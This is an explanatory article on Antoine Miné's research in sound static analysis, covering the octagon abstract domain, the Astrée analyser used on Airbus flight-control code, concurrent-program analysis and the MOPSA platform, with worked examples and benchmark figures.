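# Antoine Miné: from the octagon domain and Astrée to the verification of machine learning

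## The doctorate and the octagon domain

Antoine Miné is a French computer scientist who builds programs that prove other programs free of certain errors. According to his home page, he is a full professor at Sorbonne Université in Paris, where he leads the APR team of the LIP6 laboratory. His best-known work is the octagon domain, a method from his doctorate for tracking relations between pairs of program variables. He also co-wrote Astrée, an analyser that Airbus has used on flight software.

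Miné's field is static analysis, which examines a program's code automatically, without running it, to establish facts about all its executions. Testing, the more common way to look for bugs, runs the program on only a sample of inputs. The errors discussed here are mostly run-time errors, which are faults during execution such as division by zero, overflow (a result too large for the space the computer reserves for it) or access outside an array. In his doctoral thesis, *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, Miné (2004) used the overflow that caused the Ariane 5 launcher to fail in 1996 as a motivating example.

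### What a sound analysis gives up

No tool can take any program, together with a question such as "can this line ever divide by zero?", and always return the right answer. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that every property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, if someone adds a division by zero as the last line of a program that otherwise never divides by zero, a perfect detector would report an error exactly when the original program finishes. The detector could therefore decide whether arbitrary programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

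Every analyser must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, on some programs, and its designer chooses which. An analysis is sound if every property it proves holds in all executions, under its stated assumptions. If a sound analyser issues no warning, it has proved that the errors it checks for cannot occur. Because it approximates the program's behaviour, it sometimes cannot decide whether an error is possible, and it may then raise a false alarm, which is a warning about an error that cannot occur. A tool that warned about every line would be sound, so the hard part is to keep false alarms few without making the computing time too long.

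Miné works within abstract interpretation, Patrick and Radhia Cousot's theory of replacing a program's exact behaviour with a computable approximation that covers it. The set of all values that the variables could have at a given line of a program is usually impossible to compute. The analyser therefore works with an abstract domain, a family of properties it can represent, with operations to compute on them. The result of each operation covers everything the corresponding instruction could produce, and where two branches of the program meet, the result covers both. Because each step covers every possible behaviour, the whole analysis does too.

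The simplest useful example is the interval domain, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. If x lies in [0, 10] and y in [2, 3], then x − y lies in [0 − 3, 10 − 2] = [−3, 8]. If one branch leaves x in [0, 1] and the other leaves it in [8, 9], the merged interval is [0, 9]. The analyser must then allow for values from 2 to 7 that never occur, and extra values like these cause false alarms.

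Suppose a program sets i to 0 and then uses a loop to add 1 as long as i is below 100. At the top of the loop, the analyser computes [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. If the limit were unknown at the time of the analysis, this would never stop. Widening forces the analysis of a loop to end by giving up bounds that keep growing. On intervals, it compares one pass with the next. Here the lower bound has not changed and stays at 0, while the upper bound has grown and becomes +∞. The next pass adds nothing new to [0, +∞), so the iteration stops. A further pass, called narrowing, can then recover some of the lost precision. Inside the loop, the test guarantees i ≤ 99, so i ≤ 100 after the addition, and the interval shrinks to [0, 100].

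### Why intervals fall short

A program has a variable x that can take any value in [0, 10]. It copies x with y := x and then tests whether y ≤ 5. If the test succeeds, x is also at most 5. An interval analysis narrows y to [0, 5] but leaves x at [0, 10], because it does not record that the two are equal. If the next line uses x as an index into an array with positions 0 to 5, the analysis raises a false alarm. A domain that keeps the fact x − y = 0 can combine it with y ≤ 5 to obtain x ≤ 5. Domains that can express such links between variables are called relational.

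An analyser sometimes needs a link between variables to prove a fact about just one of them, as a small loop in Miné's thesis shows. The program starts with x = 10 and y = 0, and as long as x is not 0 it subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y. At the end y = 10, which an interval can express, but an interval analysis finds only y ≥ 0. To prove that y = 10, the analyser has to carry x + y = 10 through every turn of the loop, and an interval cannot express that link.

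A relational domain for such cases had existed since 1978, when Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced the polyhedron domain. It records arbitrary linear inequalities among any number of variables, and it handles all the examples above. However, the time and memory it needs grow exponentially in practice with the number of variables. Implementations describe a polyhedron both by its inequalities and by its corners, because some operations are easier on one description and some on the other. The two descriptions can differ enormously in size. For example, a box that gives each of 20 variables a lower and an upper bound has 40 inequalities but more than a million corners.

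According to the thesis, no domain for inequalities lay between these extremes until the late 1990s. Miné's octagon domain fills the gap. It is a relational domain of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is any constant. Each constraint involves at most two variables, each with coefficient +1 or −1. In two dimensions, such constraints define a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name.

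A small example shows how precise the domain is. Suppose y lies in [0, 5] and a program executes x := 2y, then tests y ≤ 1. If the test succeeds, x is at most 2. An octagon cannot represent x = 2y, but the thesis's assignment rule uses the range of 2y − y = y to record 0 ≤ x − y ≤ 5. After the test, this gives x ≤ 1 + 5 = 6.

| Domain | Constraints | Cost in the number of variables | Bound found on x |
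|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a ≤ x ≤ b | linear | x ≤ 10 |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | quadratic memory, cubic time per operation at worst | x ≤ 6 |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | exponential in practice | x ≤ 2 |

### Inside the octagon domain

The construction starts from the difference-bound matrix, a data structure that researchers had already developed for verifying models of systems with clocks. The matrix stores constraints of the form x − y ≤ c. It has one row and one column per variable, and each entry holds the upper bound on one difference, or +∞ if no bound is known. The matrix can be read as a road map, with variables as towns and bounds as distances. Adding x − y ≤ 3 to y − z ≤ 4 gives x − z ≤ 7, just as the length of a route through a third town is the sum of its two legs. Finding the tightest implied bound for every pair of variables therefore means finding all the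 shortest paths. The result is called the shortest-path closure, and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes it in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables.

A sum such as x + y is not a difference, so it does not fit. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, got round this by giving each variable two signed copies: x⁺ stands for x, and x⁻ stands for −x. Sums then turn into differences:

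- x + y ≤ c becomes x⁺ − y⁻ ≤ c, and also y⁺ − x⁻ ≤ c.
- x − y ≤ c becomes x⁺ − y⁺ ≤ c, and also y⁻ − x⁻ ≤ c.
- x ≤ c becomes x⁺ − x⁻ ≤ 2c, and x ≥ c becomes x⁻ − x⁺ ≤ −2c.

With n variables, the matrix has 2n rows and 2n columns. Every constraint on two different variables appears in it twice, and the two entries must agree, so Miné's implementation stores 2n(n + 1) numbers instead of 4n².

The constraints x + y ≤ 4 and x − y ≤ 2, written with signed copies of the variables, include x⁺ − y⁻ ≤ 4 and y⁻ − x⁻ ≤ 2. These two inequalities share y⁻, so they form a path, and adding them gives x⁺ − x⁻ ≤ 6. Since x⁺ stands for x and x⁻ for −x, this means 2x ≤ 6, or x ≤ 3. The shortest-path closure finds this bound with no special treatment.

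It misses others, because it treats x⁺ and x⁻ as two unrelated variables when one is in fact the negative of the other. Suppose an octagon holds only x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2. The matrix then contains x⁺ − x⁻ ≤ 6 and y⁺ − y⁻ ≤ 4. These two roads have no town in common, so no path joins them and the closure derives nothing about x + y. But 2x ≤ 6 and 2y ≤ 4 plainly imply x + y ≤ (6 + 4)/2 = 5. Miné added a strengthening step that does exactly this: it halves the sum of two single-variable entries and keeps the result wherever it beats the current bound. (In the system of the previous paragraph, x + y ≤ 4 was there from the start, so the 5 would change nothing. The step matters where the analyser has only separate bounds on x and y.)

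The two steps must be combined carefully because strengthening can disturb the results of the path computation. Miné's algorithm handles one variable at a time, trying paths through each of its two signed copies and through both in succession, then running a strengthening pass. He acknowledged in his thesis that he had no simple, intuitive explanation for the exact formula, which comes from a long proof in an appendix. Computing the result, called the strong closure, still takes only cubic time.

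For rational and real numbers, the strongly closed matrix is also a normal form. Each non-empty octagon has exactly one, in which every finite bound touches the octagon, so the analyser can test whether two octagons are equal by comparing their matrices entry by entry. Strengthening makes merging two branches more precise too. Suppose one branch ends with x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, and the other with only x + y ≤ 5. The merge keeps the larger of the two bounds at each position. Strengthening gives the first matrix the bound 5 for x + y, so the merged octagon keeps x + y ≤ 5. Without strengthening, that entry would be +∞ and the merged octagon would have no constraints.

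Widening also works entry by entry, keeping each bound that has not grown since the last pass and setting the others to +∞. In the loop that counts x down from 10 and y up from 0, the first visit gives x = 10 and y = 0, and the second gives x = 9 and y = 1. The sum x + y is 10 both times, so widening keeps x + y = 10 but drops x ≥ 10 and y ≤ 0. When the loop ends, x is 0, so y is 10.

Computing the strong closure first at worst wastes time everywhere in the domain except in widening. If the analyser closes a widened matrix before widening it again, the closure can use other constraints to rebuild the bounds that widening has just deleted, and the analysis may run forever. Miné gave an explicit infinite sequence of this kind and pointed out that Shaham, Kolodner and Sagiv, whose own domain of difference constraints had appeared in 2000, had missed the problem. The analyser can avoid it by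 closing only the newly computed matrix and leaving the accumulated one unclosed.

Octagons can sometimes give the best possible bounds on a variable even when they cannot exactly represent its relation to other variables. One example in the thesis takes x in [−100, 100], computes its absolute value y, and tests whether y ≤ 69. Neither an octagon nor a polyhedron can represent y = |x| exactly, because it is not a conjunction of linear inequalities. But the octagonal constraint −y ≤ x ≤ y holds on both branches of the absolute-value computation, and together with y ≤ 69 it gives the optimal range for x, [−69, 69].

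### From a master's report to a thesis

Miné (2025), in *Bibliography*, lists a 72-page master's report from the École normale supérieure, dated September 2000, whose title already includes the phrase "two-variable difference or sum" constraints. He published the material in two conference papers the following year. The first, in May 2001, presented a domain for differences alone, later renamed the zone domain. The second, the octagon paper, added sums in October. Miné omitted the proofs from that paper for lack of space and referred readers to the master's report.

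Its running example shows why the domain needs sums of variables as well as differences. The program simulates random walks of m steps and counts where each walk ends, in an array with positions −m to m. The value of m is unknown during the analysis, so intervals are of no use. Differences alone also fail, because the lower limit on the final position a, a ≥ −m, constrains the sum a + m. The octagon analysis finds both the lower and upper limits automatically, which proves that the program never writes outside the array.

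Miné's 2002 paper *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* generalised the zone domain in a different way, by allowing the difference of two variables to lie in sets other than intervals. One resulting domain records that two variables differ by a fixed amount, up to multiples of some k. The paper also introduced the name "weakly relational" for domains between the non-relational ones, which need little computation, and the classical relational ones, which need much more. Miné reused the name in the title of the thesis.

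Miné defended his thesis, *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, on 6 December 2004. The École Polytechnique awarded the degree, but he did the research at the École normale supérieure, where his supervisor, Patrick Cousot, was then a professor. A doctoral contract from the Université Paris IX Dauphine for students of the École normale funded him. The thesis's web page lists Chris Hankin of Imperial College as president of the jury, with Roberto Giacobazzi and Helmut Seidl as reviewers. The title page adds Nicolas Halbwachs, co-inventor of the polyhedron domain, as examiner.

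Balasundaram and Kennedy had already used octagons in 1989, under the name of simple sections, to describe which parts of an array a loop touches. Others had published algorithms that test whether a collection of such constraints has any solution, but an analyser also has to assign, merge, compare and widen. Miné observed that Balasundaram and Kennedy knew their union needed the tightest possible bounds but offered no way to compute them. His strong closure algorithm computes these bounds, and it is fair to regard it, with the full set of operations built on it, as the real contribution. *The octagon abstract domain* (Miné, 2006) is the 70-page journal version, with the same quadratic memory and cubic worst-case time.

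### Limits, and what answered them

An octagon cannot represent x ≤ 2y or any constraint that links three variables. Miné illustrated the second restriction with a rate limiter, a routine whose output follows an input in [−128, 128] but moves by at most 16 at each step. The output never leaves [−128, 128], but proving this requires an exact record of the difference between the input and the previous output. That difference is stored in a third variable, so an octagon cannot represent the relation. Interval analysis finds no finite bound. Octagon analysis can prove any bound of 144 (128 plus one step of 16) or more, provided that its widening tries a list of candidate values before jumping to infinity. A bound of 144 is usually as useful as 128 for ruling out an overflow.

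Other researchers soon allowed more general constraints. In 2002, Simon, King and Howe proposed a domain with two variables per inequality and arbitrary coefficients, which can express x ≤ 2y. It is more precise than octagons but requires more computation, and its memory use has no fixed limit because two variables can share any number of inequalities. In 2004, Clarisó and Cortadella allowed any number of variables but restricted the coefficients to −1, 0 or 1. On timing problems for asynchronous circuits, their domain was almost as precise as polyhedra and took longer to run, but it used much less memory, which was the scarce resource in that application. Miné later co-designed several richer domains, including one in 2014 for octagonal constraints with absolute values.

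When the variables are integers, the strong closure can fail to detect that an octagon is empty. One example is the octagon defined by y ≤ x, x + y ≤ 3 and 2y ≥ 3, whose only solution is x = y = 3/2. The exact method that Miné derived from work by Harvey and Stuckey takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of variables. In practice he treated integers as rationals, which is sound because it only adds solutions that cannot occur. In 2004 he reported that he had not yet found a real program for which the exact method was necessary. Floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use in place of exact real numbers, needed separate treatment, which became important for Astrée.

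The most serious practical limit was the running time of strong closure, which grows with the cube of the number of variables. For a program with 1,000 variables, a single octagon needs about two million matrix entries, and one strong closure takes billions of elementary operations. An analyser may need a closure after many of the program's instructions. In Astrée, Miné and his colleagues avoided the problem by grouping variables into many small octagons. Outside Astrée, better software reduced the problem, and a shared library made that software easy to distribute.

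Miné had released his octagon code as a C library by the time of his thesis. In 2009 he and Bertrand Jeannet presented Apron, a library of numerical abstract domains that includes the octagons. Apron provides a common interface to domains that differ in precision and in how much computation they need, so a developer can write an analyser once and try it with intervals, octagons or polyhedra. The interface also allows a faster octagon implementation to replace the old one without changing the analysers that use it.

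In *Making numerical program analysis fast*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2015) rewrote the octagon operations behind Apron's interface and measured the effect on four published analysers. The octagon part of the analysis ran up to 146 times faster, and whole analyses ran up to 18.7 times faster. The second figure is smaller because an analyser also spends time on work other than octagons, and both are best cases rather than averages. Part of the gain comes from classic performance optimisation. The rest comes from splitting an octagon, while the analysis runs, into groups of variables that no constraint connects. A single block of 1,000 variables takes on the order of 1,000³, or a billion, steps, whereas a hundred separate blocks of ten take 100 × 10³, or a hundred thousand. An octagon whose variables all depend on one another cannot be split, so the cubic worst case still applies.

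## The CNRS years and the Astrée analyser

Octagons had their first large industrial test in Astrée, an analyser for the C code that controls aircraft, while Miné was still a doctoral student. A group at the École normale supérieure began writing Astrée in late 2001, and he was still publishing on it in 2017. For part of that time he was a chargé de recherche (junior researcher) at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. According to his home page, he worked in the school's computer science department, in a team shared with the computing institute INRIA. He held the post in March 2012, when a journal article gave the CNRS as his employer. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2015), a survey of the Astrée work by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, lists him at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, now part of Sorbonne Université.

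On 28 May 2013, Miné defended his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation of concurrent programs* (Miné, 2013) dealt with programs whose parts run at the same time, which had by then become his main subject.

The main early paper on Astrée had eight authors: Bruno Blanchet, Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot, Jérôme Feret, Laurent Mauborgne, Miné, David Monniaux and Xavier Rival. The publications listed on the project's web page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, show roughly who did what. Feret wrote on digital filters, Mauborgne and Rival on distinguishing between paths through a program, and Monniaux on spreading the analysis over several processors. Miné's papers cover octagons, floating-point arithmetic, the simplification of expressions, and the model of computer memory that lets Astrée follow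 pointers.

### What Astrée proves

Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, including invalid pointers and floating-point results that are infinite or undefined. It is sound, but its proofs depend on stated assumptions, such as the range of each sensor's values and the size of integers on the target machine. The proofs also don't show that a program does its job, since a program with no run-time errors can still, for example, steer the wrong way. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) acknowledged that Astrée addressed "only part of the challenge".

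Airbus had evaluated the existing tools before the project began. According to Mauborgne's slides *ASTRÉE*, the company could not afford to investigate many false alarms or to hire highly trained experts to do it. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues estimated in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, clearing them by hand would take several person-years.

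To solve this, they built an analyser for one family of programs. A tool generates most of the code in this family from diagrams drawn by control engineers. Every program in the family sets up its variables, then loops forever, reading the sensors, computing, writing the outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. The programs never allocate memory while running or use recursion (functions that call themselves), both of which make C hard to analyse.

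The team began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to where the analysis had lost information. Sometimes they rewrote an existing operation that was too crude. When no available domain could express the fact they needed, they designed a new one. A single fix typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds.

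Event counters were one cause of false alarms. Interval analysis finds no upper limit for a counter that may go up by one at each tick, so the analyser warns of an overflow. But an aircraft flies for a limited time, so the team added a domain that compares each variable with a hidden clock. If the main loop runs at most 3.6 million times, a counter that starts at zero cannot exceed 3.6 million, well below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit signed integer.

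Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, were harder. A typical filter computes its next output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus a new input, here assumed to lie in [−1, 1]. If both earlier outputs lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic can only bound the next one by 2.2M + 1, which is larger than M, so the bound grows at each step. The real outputs stay bounded, however, because two successive outputs X and Y always satisfy X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ 37.5. This describes an ellipse that keeps X within about ±13.8 (ignoring rounding, which the actual domain takes into account). There is little reason to make a general-purpose analyser look for ellipses, but flight-control code contains many such filters.

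The main program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The analyser the team started from raised 1,200 false alarms on it. After the refinements, 11 remained, or 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC.

Even with 11 alarms, someone has to show by hand that none of them is a real error. The project's web page reports that in November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, and raised no alarms. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and used 300 megabytes of memory.

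### Many small octagons

Strong closure takes cubic time, so a single octagon over 10,000 variables was infeasible. Astrée instead uses a separate octagon for each small group of variables, which the team called a pack.

Astrée chooses the packs from the layout of the source code. It creates one pack for each block of C code enclosed in curly braces. The pack contains the variables that appear together in the block's linear assignments and tests, ignoring any nested blocks. Variables used together are the most likely to need a relation between them. The method can miss a useful relation, which may cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the analysis unsound, because dropping a constraint only enlarges the set of behaviours the analyser allows for.

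On the 132,000-line program, this produced 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each. If every pack had exactly four variables, closing all of them once would take about 166,000 steps (2,600 × 4³). The team guessed that for this family the number of packs grows in proportion to program length while their size stays constant, which would make the total number of steps linear in program length. They also tried larger packs and found no gain in precision.

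Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons improved the result. Astrée reports which ones did, so the team could run a full analysis at night and use only their packs of variables the next day. This cut the analysis time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes, and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. Astrée fixes its packs before the analysis starts, whereas the later octagon library of Singh, Püschel and Vechev computes its groups during the analysis.

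### Rounding errors

The octagon algorithms rely on exact addition, but floating-point addition is not exact. An example on the project's web page sets x to about 10³⁸, computes y = x + 10²¹ and z = x − 10²¹, and prints y − z. The exact answer is 2 × 10²¹, but the program prints 0 because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10³⁸ are so far apart that adding or subtracting 10²¹ changes nothing. An analyser that treated these variables as real numbers could therefore "prove" a false claim about the program.

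In 2004 Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, kept the octagons as constraints on exact real numbers and changed the expressions fed to them. His method replaces each rounded operation with an expression over the reals whose coefficients are intervals, wide enough to cover every possible rounding error. For 32-bit numbers the relative error is at most 2⁻²³, about one part in eight million. There is also an absolute error of at most 2⁻¹⁴⁹, for results very close to zero. The rounded sum of Y and Z, stored in X, becomes

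X = [1 − 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³] × (Y + Z) + [−2⁻¹⁴⁹, 2⁻¹⁴⁹].

Suppose Y and Z both lie in [0, 1]. In exact arithmetic X − Y equals Z, so it is at most 1. With the interval coefficients, X − Y is at most 2⁻²³ × Y + (1 + 2⁻²³) × Z + 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which is largest when Y and Z are both 1. The octagon therefore records X − Y ≤ 1 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.00000024. This bound is slightly weaker than the exact one, but it holds for the number the machine computes, whichever way the machine rounds.

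The analyser itself also computes with floating-point numbers, for speed, so it rounds every octagon bound upwards. As a result, a closed matrix is no longer a normal form, as it was in the original domain. The analysis of a loop ends when another pass adds nothing new, but rounding could push a bound out slightly on each pass and keep the analysis from ending. Miné therefore enlarged unstable bounds by a small margin, chosen by experiment, to absorb the rounding errors.

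Rewriting expressions has a second benefit. If X lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic evaluates X − 0.2X as [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of X as unrelated. Apart from rounding, the expression simplifies to 0.8X, which gives [0, 0.8]. The simplification fails if the code first stores 0.2X in another variable. In *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (2006), Miné addressed this by having the analyser record the expression last assigned to each variable and substitute it where that helps.

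Miné measured what each ingredient contributed on the same 132,000-line program. All the runs used intervals.

| Added to intervals | Alarms | Time | Passes over the main loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 922 | 27 min | 150 |
| Rewritten expressions | 825 | 67 min | 176 |
| Rewritten expressions and octagons | 639 | 54 min | 69 |
| Rewritten expressions and filter domains | 363 | 149 min | 211 |
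| All three | 6 | 76 min | 72 |

Octagons remove 186 alarms when the filter domains are off and 357 when they are on, so much of their value depends on other domains first bounding the filtered signals. They also halve the running time of the most precise analysis. Each pass takes longer with octagons, but the analyser needs about a third as many passes to find a stable loop property. Miné found that changing three lines of the program would eliminate the last six alarms without affecting what the program does.

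### Programs with several threads

Flight-control programs of this kind are a single loop. Other avionics software increasingly consists of several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor and share its memory. Running Astrée on each thread separately would be unsound, because one thread can change a variable while another is using it. Trying every order of execution is impractical, because even two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

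Miné (2012) offered a way around this problem in *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, which extended a conference paper from the previous year. The analyser examines one thread at a time and records the values that thread may store in each shared variable, called its interferences. When another thread reads the variable, the analyser considers the reading thread's own last value and every value in the other threads' interferences. It starts with no interferences, collects them by analysing every thread, and repeats the analysis with the updated interferences until a full round adds nothing new. Widening ensures that the process ends.

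A program with two threads shows how the method loses precision. A shared variable x starts at 0, and each thread adds 1 to it once, so x cannot exceed 2. In the first round, the analyser finds that each thread can write 1. In the second round, each thread may read the other's 1 and write 2, and in the third it may write 3. Widening then extends the possible values to all positive values. The interferences record what a thread can write but not when or how often, so the analyser cannot establish that each addition happens only once.

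This crudeness has an advantage when compilers and processors reorder a thread's reads and writes, as they often do to save time. Such reordering is harmless in a single thread, but with several threads it can produce results that no interleaving of the original instructions would give. Interferences carry no information about order, and Miné proved that the analysis stays sound under a large class of these reorderings. He recovered some precision by tracking locks and thread priorities. If a lock prevents two threads from using a variable at the same time, the analyser can ignore writes that the lock makes invisible.

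His prototype, Thésée, required about 10,000 lines of changes and additions to an analyser of 100,000 lines. He tried it on an avionics program of 1.7 million lines with 15 threads, together with a hand-written model of the operating system. The interferences stopped changing after five rounds, and the analysis took 27 hours. In mid-2010 the prototype raised 12,257 alarms. Eighteen months of improvements reduced the number to 2,136, about one per 800 lines.

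Some of the remaining alarms came from the coarse treatment of interferences, and Miné published a relational version of the method in 2014. Others were unrelated to threads and arose because the program sorted linked lists and handled text, which Astrée's domains did not describe well. Miné had not yet traced the cause of the rest.

In *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, Miné and Delmas (2015) describe using AstréeA, the successor to Thésée, at Airbus to analyse large applications written for two different operating-system interfaces and a small part of an operating system. David Delmas worked at Airbus, where multithreaded programs range from a few hundred thousand to a few million lines. Industrial engineers carried out some of the studies themselves. This was a useful test because the tool had until then depended on its designers.

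### Use at Airbus and commercial sale

In January 2004, the team began extending Astrée to the flight-control code of the Airbus A380. Airbus was using the analyser by the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. AbsInt, a German software company, has sold it since 2009. In 2017, AbsInt staff and members of the original team, including Miné, published a paper on finding run-time errors and conflicts between threads in car software.

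By 2015, according to Miné and Delmas, Airbus was using Astrée industrially on control programs of up to 650,000 lines, which have to meet the most demanding level of the aviation software standard DO-178. The company ran these analyses before certification. It planned to claim certification credit for them, meaning that the authorities would accept Astrée's results in place of some manual reviews, but the tool first had to be qualified. Revision C of the standard, which has applied to new software developments since 2014, is more favourable to this use. A supplement to it recognises abstract interpretation as a method, provided the applicant can justify that the analysis is sound, which excludes bug-finding tools that may miss errors.

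A proof about C code also does not rule out errors that the compiler introduces when translating it into machine code. Airbus was therefore experimenting with CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that its output behaves like its input. With both tools, Airbus expected to also replace some tests of the finished program.

### How far the results carry over

Astrée's record arguably depends on a narrow class of programs. The team chose code with no recursion, no memory allocation and a rigid structure, then spent years adapting the analyser to it. Miné conceded much of this in 2012, writing that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but "cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently".

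The team's method was to specialise the analyser for a family of programs. No analyser can be precise on every program, but Blanchet and colleagues pointed to a theoretical result that, for any finite set of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision. They bet that something close to this would work in practice for a whole family. Because Astrée consists of separate domains, specialists can adapt it to another family by adding new ones. Miné cited a study of space software as evidence that this takes limited effort for related applications. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris of Airbus described two stages of specialisation: designers fit the tool to a family of programs, and the engineers who use it then tune it for each program.

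The Thésée experiment is the best available test of this answer, and it supports both sides. Before the refinements, the team's analyser raised about one alarm per 110 lines on the 132,000-line program. Thésée inherited all the domains developed since then, yet it started at about one per 140 on a new kind of program. The comparison is rough, since threads add alarms of their own, but Miné blamed the high starting figure on the lack of specialisation. The later improvements, all made to the domains and none to the handling of threads, removed more than four-fifths of the alarms, which shows that refinement works outside flight control. Still, the remaining 2,136 alarms are far too many to call the program proved, and reducing them to that number took an expert in abstract interpretation a year and a half. The need for so much expert work is a serious obstacle for software without Airbus behind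 it, and Miné's next analyser, MOPSA, was an attempt to make domains easier to reuse.

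## The professorship and the MOPSA analyser

By 2015 Miné had left the CNRS for what is now Sorbonne Université. Besides leading the APR team, he shares responsibility for the LIP6 laboratory's research on safety, security and reliability, according to *MINÉ Antoine*, his profile at SCAI, the university's centre for artificial intelligence. From 2016 to 2021 he was a junior member of the Institut Universitaire de France, which gives selected academics more time for research.

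In the same years he held a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (no. 681393). He described its aims in *Catching all bugs before execution*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. He wrote that Astrée's results were "limited to the specific, well-controlled context of critical embedded systems". He wanted sound analysis of larger and more varied programs, in a form engineers could use on general-purpose software. His main target was open-source code, especially the programs at the core of the Internet.

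Such software has many of the features that Astrée's designers could exclude. It allocates memory as it runs, handles text, calls large libraries and often combines several languages. It also changes constantly, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

The project produced MOPSA, short for Modular Open Platform for Static Analysis, an open-source analyser written in OCaml. When Miné, Abdelraouf Ouadjaout and Matthieu Journault presented it in *Design of a Modular Platform for Static Analysis* (2018), it could not yet analyse full programs. In *Design of the MOPSA Abstract Interpreter* (2024), slides for a master's course, Miné credited ten contributors, including himself.

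### Small domains that rewrite programs

Many analysers first translate every program into a simple intermediate language. This leaves fewer constructs to handle and lets all source languages share the same domains. But the translation discards structure that the original program made explicit, and it may not suit a language as different as Python. MOPSA instead keeps the program's syntax tree, the data structure that records how its statements and expressions nest, and translates a piece of the tree only when the analysis reaches it.

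A small component that handles only C loops rewrites a loop such as `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)` as `i = 0` followed by a `while` loop whose body ends with `i++`. Another component, which handles only `while` loops, then applies widening. Python's `for` loop has its own component, which produces a `while` loop that fetches the next item until none are left. Because the rewriting happens during the analysis, it can use facts already established, for example to simplify a loop over a range of integers. According to Miné, the drawbacks are lower speed and the risk of meeting a construct that no component can handle.

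Domains also cooperate by rewriting expressions. Computers store integers in a fixed number of bits, but many domains, such as polyhedra, model integers as unbounded. MOPSA's machine-number domain translates between the two. For example, a program might compute x + 1, where x is a 32-bit signed integer. If x lies in [0, 10], the sum cannot overflow, and the domain passes x + 1 on as ordinary arithmetic. If x could be 2,147,483,647, the domain reports a possible overflow and adds an explicit operation that wraps the result around to the negative numbers.

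A rewriting can split into cases, as it does in MOPSA's string-length domain. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, and for each string a, the domain introduces a variable v for the position of the first zero. When the program tests whether a[i] is zero, the domain compares i with v. The test is false if i < v, true if i = v, and unknown if i > v. The numeric domains handle these comparisons like any others, so they can relate v to the program's own variables.

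Two domains can also tighten each other's results directly. If the interval domain gives the range [1, 10] for x and another domain gives the constraint that x is a multiple of 4, x must lie in [4, 8]. MOPSA defines this exchange outside both domains, so developers can add or remove it without editing either one.

### A loop over an array of strings

Miné's slides illustrate the domains with a C program of a few lines. A C program receives its command-line arguments as argv, an array of pointers to strings with a null pointer after the last argument, and argc, the number of arguments. The example moves a pointer p along argv until it reaches the null pointer. At each step it calls strlen, which measures a string by searching for its zero byte, and adds 1 to a counter i. The analysis has to prove that strlen always receives a valid string and that i never overflows, for any number of arguments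 of any length.

| Domain | What it records |
|---|---|
| Memory | The variables argc, argv, p and i, and one block S that stands for all the argument strings |
| Numeric | argc ≥ 1; argv has argc + 1 entries; p's position in argv equals i and is at most argc; S has at least one byte |
| Pointer | p points into argv; entries 0 to argc − 1 point to S; entry argc is null |
| String | S contains a zero byte within its bounds |

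Inside the loop, the entry at p is not null, so p is not at entry argc and its position is at most argc − 1. The numeric domain records that i equals this position, so i is also at most argc − 1. This means i + 1 is at most argc, which is a machine integer, so i + 1 cannot overflow. The entry at p points to S, which contains a zero byte, so strlen stops before reading past the end of the string.

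No single domain could prove either fact. The overflow proof also needs a relational domain, to record that i equals p's position.

### Alarms on C programs

A sound analysis needs the source code of every function the program calls, or a model of it. Ouadjaout and Miné designed a language for such models and used it to describe 1,108 functions of the GNU C library. Their model of `open`, which opens a file, requires the file name to contain a zero byte. It then allows the call to return either a new file descriptor or −1 with an error code.

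The team tested MOPSA on Juliet, a collection from the US standards institute NIST that pairs each flawed program with a corrected version. On 13,261 pairs covering 12 kinds of error, MOPSA reported an error in every flawed version, as a sound analyser must. Miné counted a result as precise if MOPSA raised no alarm on the corrected version and exactly one on the flawed version. MOPSA was precise on all the tests for memory freed twice, 89% of those for overflows of arrays on the stack, and 52% of those for integer overflow.

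Real programs are harder to analyse. On 77 programs from Coreutils, the standard GNU command-line tools, with about 4,200 lines each, MOPSA raised 4,715 alarms using intervals. That is roughly one per 70 lines, whereas Astrée's team started with one per 110 on flight-control code. Switching to polyhedra removed only 64 alarms and added 55 minutes to the 77-minute run, which suggests that missing numerical relations cause few of the alarms.

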